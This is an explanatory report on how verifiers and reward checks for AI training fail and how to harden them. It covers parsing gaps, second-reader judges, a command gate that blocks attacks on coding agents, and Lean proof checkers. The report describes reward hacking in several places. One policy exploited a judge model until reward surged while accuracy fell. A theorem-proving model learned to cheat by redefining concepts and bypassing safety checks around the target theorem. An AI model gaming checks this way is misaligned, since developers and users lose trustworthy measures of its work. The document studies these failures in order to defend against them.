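In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a clinician reviewed ten facts that an extractor had taken from medical consultations and found evidence for all ten. The review tested how often the extracted facts were right, but it could not detect facts that the extractor had left out. The sample was also small. An extractor that was right 90% of the time would get all ten right about 35% of the time.

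As a rough rule, if reviewers find no errors in n random outputs, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. They would need to read about 300 approved outputs to rule out a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. Human review is therefore good for finding common failures, but it takes a lot of reading to show that there are no rare ones.

The result also depends on which outputs the reviewers sample. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports an audit of a model's real outputs that confirmed 99 of the verifier's 101 acceptances and 74 of its 76 rejections. The paper's false-accept rate of 2.0% (2 of 101) is the share of accepted outputs that were wrong, which is q in the formulas above. The share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepted was also low in this sample, at 2.6% (2 of the 76 wrong outputs). But if nearly all outputs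 are correct, q can be very low even when the verifier accepts every wrong one.

Reviewers also need a clear definition of an error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined all 2,821 programs in one experiment that passed a weak set of tests but failed a larger one. The first set of rules classified 68.84% of these programs as truly wrong, and refining the rules lowered the figure to 47.57%. In other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or required a different convention. Counting every program that failed the larger set as a false accept would have given about twice the number finally confirmed.

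### What to report about a verifier

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of details that every training study should report, including the verifier's version, coverage and extraction settings. These details matter because the same library can give very different results under different settings, as Xin found with Math-Verify.

Gupta and Joshi also ask for false-accept and false-reject rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training, because the outputs change in between. In one study they cite, a verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That study compared different models rather than one model over the course of training, so it supports the recommendation only indirectly. Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that direct evidence from training is still lacking.

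A third item is an independent score, which researchers record alongside the reward but do not use for training. In the digit experiment, such a score would have shown that correctness fell to 2.2% while the reward was near 100%. If scoring every output is impractical, researchers can score a random sample at regular intervals.

The list does not specifically include extraction recall, which matters most for verifiers that search for violations. Such a verifier can return a verdict on every input and still miss a large share of the content. Recall on planted violations would help measure how much it misses, especially if researchers reported it separately for each form of writing.

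The independent score also needs its own extraction step. In SWE-bench, for example, a second score computed by running the old parser on the test logs could have contained the same errors, however good its tests were.

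## Which designs stop unread content from passing, and what do they cost?

A developer can stop unread content from passing by refusing any output that the parser cannot read in full, rewriting each output into a standard form, or acting only on the parsed version that passed the check. All three methods also reject or alter some good outputs. A second reader can catch missed content too, but only if it re-examines outputs that passed the first check.

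| Design | What happens to content the parser cannot read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse unreadable input | The whole output fails or goes to a person | Good outputs in unusual forms also fail |
| Rewrite into a standard form | The new version omits it, or the program refuses the input | Each format needs its own strict parser |
| Act only on the parsed version | It has no effect, because nothing else receives the original | The parser must support everything users need |
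| Add a second reader | The second reader may find it | Extra time, and the second reader's own errors |

### Refusing what the parser cannot read

A parser for a fully defined format can match every character of an input to a rule. If some text fits no rule, the verifier rejects the whole input, so it can block a violation without identifying it.

Suppose a verifier receives 1,000 outputs and its parser cannot read 60 of them in full. Ten of the 60 contain a violation that the parser misses, and the other 50 are fine. If the verifier fails open, it approves the ten bad outputs. If it fails closed, it rejects them but also rejects the 50 good ones. A person could review all 60 and avoid both errors, but that would take time.

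The 50 false rejects should become rarer during training as the policy adapts to the parser, but failing open could make the ten hidden violations more common.

These designs can still reject many correct answers at first. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 mathematical answers that the rule-based checker Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these confirmed all but one. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

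All 226,000 answers were in the box that the instructions required. This fixed format let the checker locate each answer but did not ensure that the checker could interpret it.

Xu and colleagues also trained two Qwen models with this checker and had language models recheck the answers. In one example from early in training, the checker found no correct answer to 50% of the questions, while the language models found none for 35%. For the 15% where only the language models found a correct answer, every answer received a reward of zero, so the policy learned nothing from questions it had sometimes answered correctly.

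A fixed format also leaves any text outside it unchecked. Suppose a medical assistant must put its factual claims in a numbered list, and the verifier checks only the list. If the assistant adds a paragraph below, the patient reads advice that the verifier never checked. To prevent this, the developer has to reject outputs with extra text or delete that text before anyone uses it. Deleting it does no harm if the user needs only a final answer, but a user who wanted an explanation would lose it.

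Refusal also requires the parser to detect when it has left something unread. A parser can do this for the simple formats of language-theoretic security, but not for prose. Refusing every text that contains a sentence yielding no claims would reject almost all texts.

### Rewriting input into one standard form

HTTP-Normalizer, the filter that Akhavani and colleagues built to protect web firewalls, refuses some requests and rewrites others. It handles only multipart requests. Its parser follows the grammar in the internet standards and stores each request in a data structure that has room only for the necessary parts. The filter then writes a new request from that structure.

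The new request omits optional and outdated parts and has uniform spacing and capitalisation. It is always well formed, because the structure cannot represent a malformed request. If a necessary part of the original request is malformed or relies on an outdated feature, the filter refuses the request.

The protection works only if both the firewall and the website receive the rewritten request. An answer checker also puts answers into a standard form, but it normally uses that form only for the check and leaves the original output unchanged. That is harmless when the output is only scored. If another program will run the output, that program should receive the rewritten version, because it may interpret the original differently from the checker.

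Akhavani and colleagues tested the filter on 63 requests that had bypassed a firewall, covering all 12 classes of multipart bypass. The filter refused 55 and rewrote eight, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked the eight rewritten requests. Most of the protection came from refusal. Rewriting mainly helps by avoiding some false rejects, because a legitimate request with odd spacing can continue in a corrected form.

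The filter accepted every valid example from the test suites of three software projects. Those examples are probably tidier than requests from old or faulty programs, so the result is weak evidence of how many real users the filter would block. Akhavani and colleagues built it to show that a solution was possible, so they did not measure the delay it adds.

The demonstration is also narrow, since 856 of the study's 1,207 bypasses used JSON or XML, which the filter does not handle. The researchers did not run their fuzzer against the filter. They argued that the firewall would block any new request that got through the filter, because that request was not among the bypasses they had found. This argument is weak, because a few hours of fuzzing cannot have found every bypass.

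### Acting only on what passed the check

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) applied a stricter design to AI coding agents, which run commands on a developer's computer. A program called a gate decides whether to run each command automatically or ask the developer first. In all eight agents Li tested, the gate approved a command based on its own parse, then passed the original text to another program, which parsed it again.

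Li's alternative, ShellPlan (November 2026), reads a command once and turns it into a plan, a structured record of the programs to run, their arguments and the files to open. It refuses to automatically run commands that use features it does not support. It lists the permitted options for 20 common tools and refuses anything not listed. It then starts the approved programs directly from the plan. No other program interprets the original text, so any part of it missing from the plan cannot take effect.

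Li proved that, in a formal model, ShellPlan starts only programs in the approved plan, apart from a few fixed read-only checks of its own. A second proof shows that those programs can change only certain files, assuming that the 20 tools behave as specified and that the software outside the project folder is trustworthy.

An earlier version without the lists of permitted options admitted 32 of 55 attacks in one test set, even though it read the command only once. The finished version admitted none of the 4,174 attack cases in six test sets, including that one.

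Li then gave ten models a mix of attack tasks and ordinary tasks. Nobody was available to approve commands, so a request for approval counted as a refusal, though the model could try another approach.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 |
| Gate from Roo Code, a coding agent | 56 | 84 | 2.11 milliseconds |
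| Judge model | 6 | 87 | 6.06 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 milliseconds |

The judge model let more ordinary work through than ShellPlan did, but it allowed six attacks and took thousands of times longer.

Models completed 19 fewer ordinary tasks with ShellPlan than with no gate. Fifteen of these losses were among 40 tasks whose prompts deliberately asked for features ShellPlan does not support. On the other 60, which were standard development tasks, completions fell only from 53 to 49. Stronger models usually found another way to do the work. The six leading models completed 56 of their 60 tasks with ShellPlan, while the four smaller ones completed 18 of 40, down from 33 without a gate.

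How many steps a design refuses also depends on the agent's habits. Li replayed recorded sessions from real software projects and looked at steps that only read files. ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 such steps from SWE-bench Verified but none of the 108 from an agent called OpenHands. Every OpenHands command began by changing folder, which ShellPlan does not support, so for now ShellPlan is of little use to anyone running that agent. That unsupported feature and one missing tool accounted for 198 of the 221 refusals, so many of the refusals should be easy to eliminate.

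ShellPlan also has to match the behavior of the usual command interpreter, and it did in all 343 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified. Among 434 admitted commands in a broader collection, Li found one real mismatch, where ShellPlan printed the wrong text. The error was harmless, but it shows that a safe reading of a command can still differ from what the agent meant.

ShellPlan still needed testing despite the proofs. Two audits of earlier versions found 14 security flaws, and a third found a remaining case in which ShellPlan failed to protect some repository files. Approving a command also does not check the code that the command runs. When the policy let agents run a project's own tests, 44 of 398 admitted steps had prohibited effects, all from test runs.

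A fact-checker could follow the same principle by publishing only the claims it had checked. Readers would never see an unchecked claim, but they would get a list of separate facts, without the conditions and causal links that extractors tend to drop.

### Adding a second reader

TinyV, by Xu and colleagues, adds a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters to a rule-based checker. When the rules reject an answer, the model decides whether the rejection was a mistake. On a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from answers that are hard to verify, policies trained with TinyV scored up to 10% higher. Gupta and Joshi put the average gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking 6% longer.

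Huang and colleagues tested the same arrangement with Math-Verify and a small judge model. The combination accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. The 2.3-point gain in mathematics described earlier required 25.7% more training time. On general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. The judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, which may partly explain why it added more time than TinyV.

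A more accurate verifier may produce only a slightly better policy. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers but improved training results by only 0.8 points.

These systems recover correct answers that the rules rejected. They cannot catch a false accept, because the second reader never sees an answer that the rules approved. Let a₁ be the share of wrong outputs that the first reader accepts. Let a₂ be the share of the remaining wrong outputs that the second reader accepts. The combined false-accept rate is

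a₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂,

which is never lower than a₁. Similarly, let r₁ be the share of correct outputs that the first reader rejects, and r₂ the share of those that the second reader also rejects. The combined false-reject rate is r₁r₂.

Suppose the rules accept 1% of wrong answers and reject 14% of correct ones. A second reader then checks the rejected answers, accepting 5% of the wrong ones and rejecting 40% of the correct ones. False rejects fall from 14% to 5.6%, but false accepts rise from 1% to about 6%.

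The rise matters more if a policy can learn to trigger the second reader's mistakes. Huang and colleagues saw reward surge while true accuracy fell in a training run where the policy exploited a judge that re-examined answers Math-Verify had rejected. Training a judge to resist contentless answers, as in *AdvJudge-Zero*, reduces this risk. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-accept rate is unreported, so its risk is hard to assess.

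To catch missed content, the second reader has to check the outputs that the first reader approved, and an output should pass only if both accept it. This reduces false accepts but adds false rejects. The second reader, like a human reviewer, must receive the original output, not just the extracted claims.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete proof checker for Lean, which can re-examine proofs that the original kernel has approved. It can check all of Lean's main mathematical library and runs 20% to 50% slower than the kernel, so running both in turn would take roughly 2.2 to 2.5 times as long as running the kernel alone. A second checker can expose a mistake in the first, but it cannot examine a theorem that never reaches it, as happened with DeepSeek's unfinished proofs.

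### What comparator adds to the kernel's verdict

Lean's kernel checks the proof it receives, but a developer also needs to know that the formal statement is the one they asked for and that the proof's author did not change the statement's meaning elsewhere in the file. Rute (2025) listed requirements for a tool that would check both. The tool could wrongly reject a few proofs it did not support, but it must never wrongly accept one.

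Lean's developers have since built comparator, which largely follows that principle. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, describes how it works. The developer writes the required theorem in a trusted file, and the solver supplies a proof in a separate file. Comparator processes the solver's file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the file's code can do, and exports the result. It then makes three checks:

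- The theorem, and every definition that its statement uses, must match the trusted file.
- The proof may rely only on axioms that the developer has permitted.
- The kernel must accept the exported proof.

A benchmark described on Reservoir's *lean eval* page uses comparator this way. Solvers write in their own files and are not supposed to edit the files that contain the problem statement and settings.

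The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls comparator the "gold standard" but says that only high-risk uses, such as competitions with large prizes, should need it. The same guide classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious code. Reinforcement learning should probably count as high-risk too, since it rewards a model for every proof that passes the check.

Comparator rejects some valid proofs because it cannot check those that rely on running compiled code, which honest authors sometimes use to speed up large calculations. It also depends on the sandbox, the export tools and the kernel working correctly. An optional second kernel reduces the risk from kernel errors, because a false proof would then have to get past both.

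Ammanamanchi and colleagues call comparator an important step but say it does not solve every problem that can arise between the original question and the reported score. One unsolved problem they cite is the Lean fault behind DeepSeek's false proofs. This example is puzzling because comparator requires the named theorem to exist and the kernel to accept it. The faulty proofs left no theorem in Lean's record, so comparator should have rejected them.

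Their broader criticism is valid. Comparator treats the developer's formal statement as correct, so it would not catch a mistranslated problem. According to its documentation, if a problem asks the solver to supply a definition, the solver can often satisfy the formal requirements without answering the intended question. Solutions to such problems always need another verifier, possibly a person.

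### Checking the rest of the file

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward program that examined too little of each proof file. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, used it to train a model with 560 billion parameters. The program checked that each proof compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could freely edit the material around the theorem. At about step 80 of training, the pass rate jumped.

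The LongCat team sorted the ways the model had learned to cheat into nine categories, including unproved assumptions, redefined concepts and bypassed safety checks. To detect them, the team wrote a parser that turns a Lean file into a syntax tree, a structured representation of everything in the file. The reward program could then compare the original problem's tree with the submitted proof's tree and reject forbidden changes.

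The team resumed training from step 80 with this check in place. They then compared the resulting model, on 1,024 training problems, with one that had continued under the old reward.

| Checks passed | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| Proof compiles and target theorem is unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| Proof also passes the syntax-tree check | 286 | 499 |

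The old checks passed 999 proofs from the cheating model and 702 from the repaired run. The syntax-tree check rejected 713 of the 999 and 203 of the 702 (29%), which put the repaired run ahead, 499 to 286. The repaired run's rejections may have occurred because 16 further steps were too few to remove behavior that earlier training had rewarded.

This result comes closer than the earlier experiments to showing how quickly a policy can learn to put violations where a verifier does not check. However, it comes from a single run, and the cheating may have begun well before the surge made it obvious.

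The table does not show how many honest proofs the new check rejected. Lean also lets authors define their own notation, so a separate parser may read a file differently than Lean does. The LongCat team treats changes to Lean's syntax as cheating, which reduces this risk but could exclude honest proofs that use custom notation.

Comparator avoids that mismatch because it works on what Lean produced from the file, not on the text. SafeVerify, a related tool, also examines compiled files, but its Reservoir page lists several keywords it cannot easily detect in them and suggests scanning the source for those keywords. A developer who wants protection against both the mismatch and missed keywords can therefore use a source check as well as comparator.

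Neither check can establish that the formal statement matches the original problem. The LongCat team had two language models vote on whether they matched, and replaced benchmark statements that failed with versions written by its own model. That may have repaired some bad translations, but it reintroduces fallible AI judges into a process that otherwise relies on formal proof.
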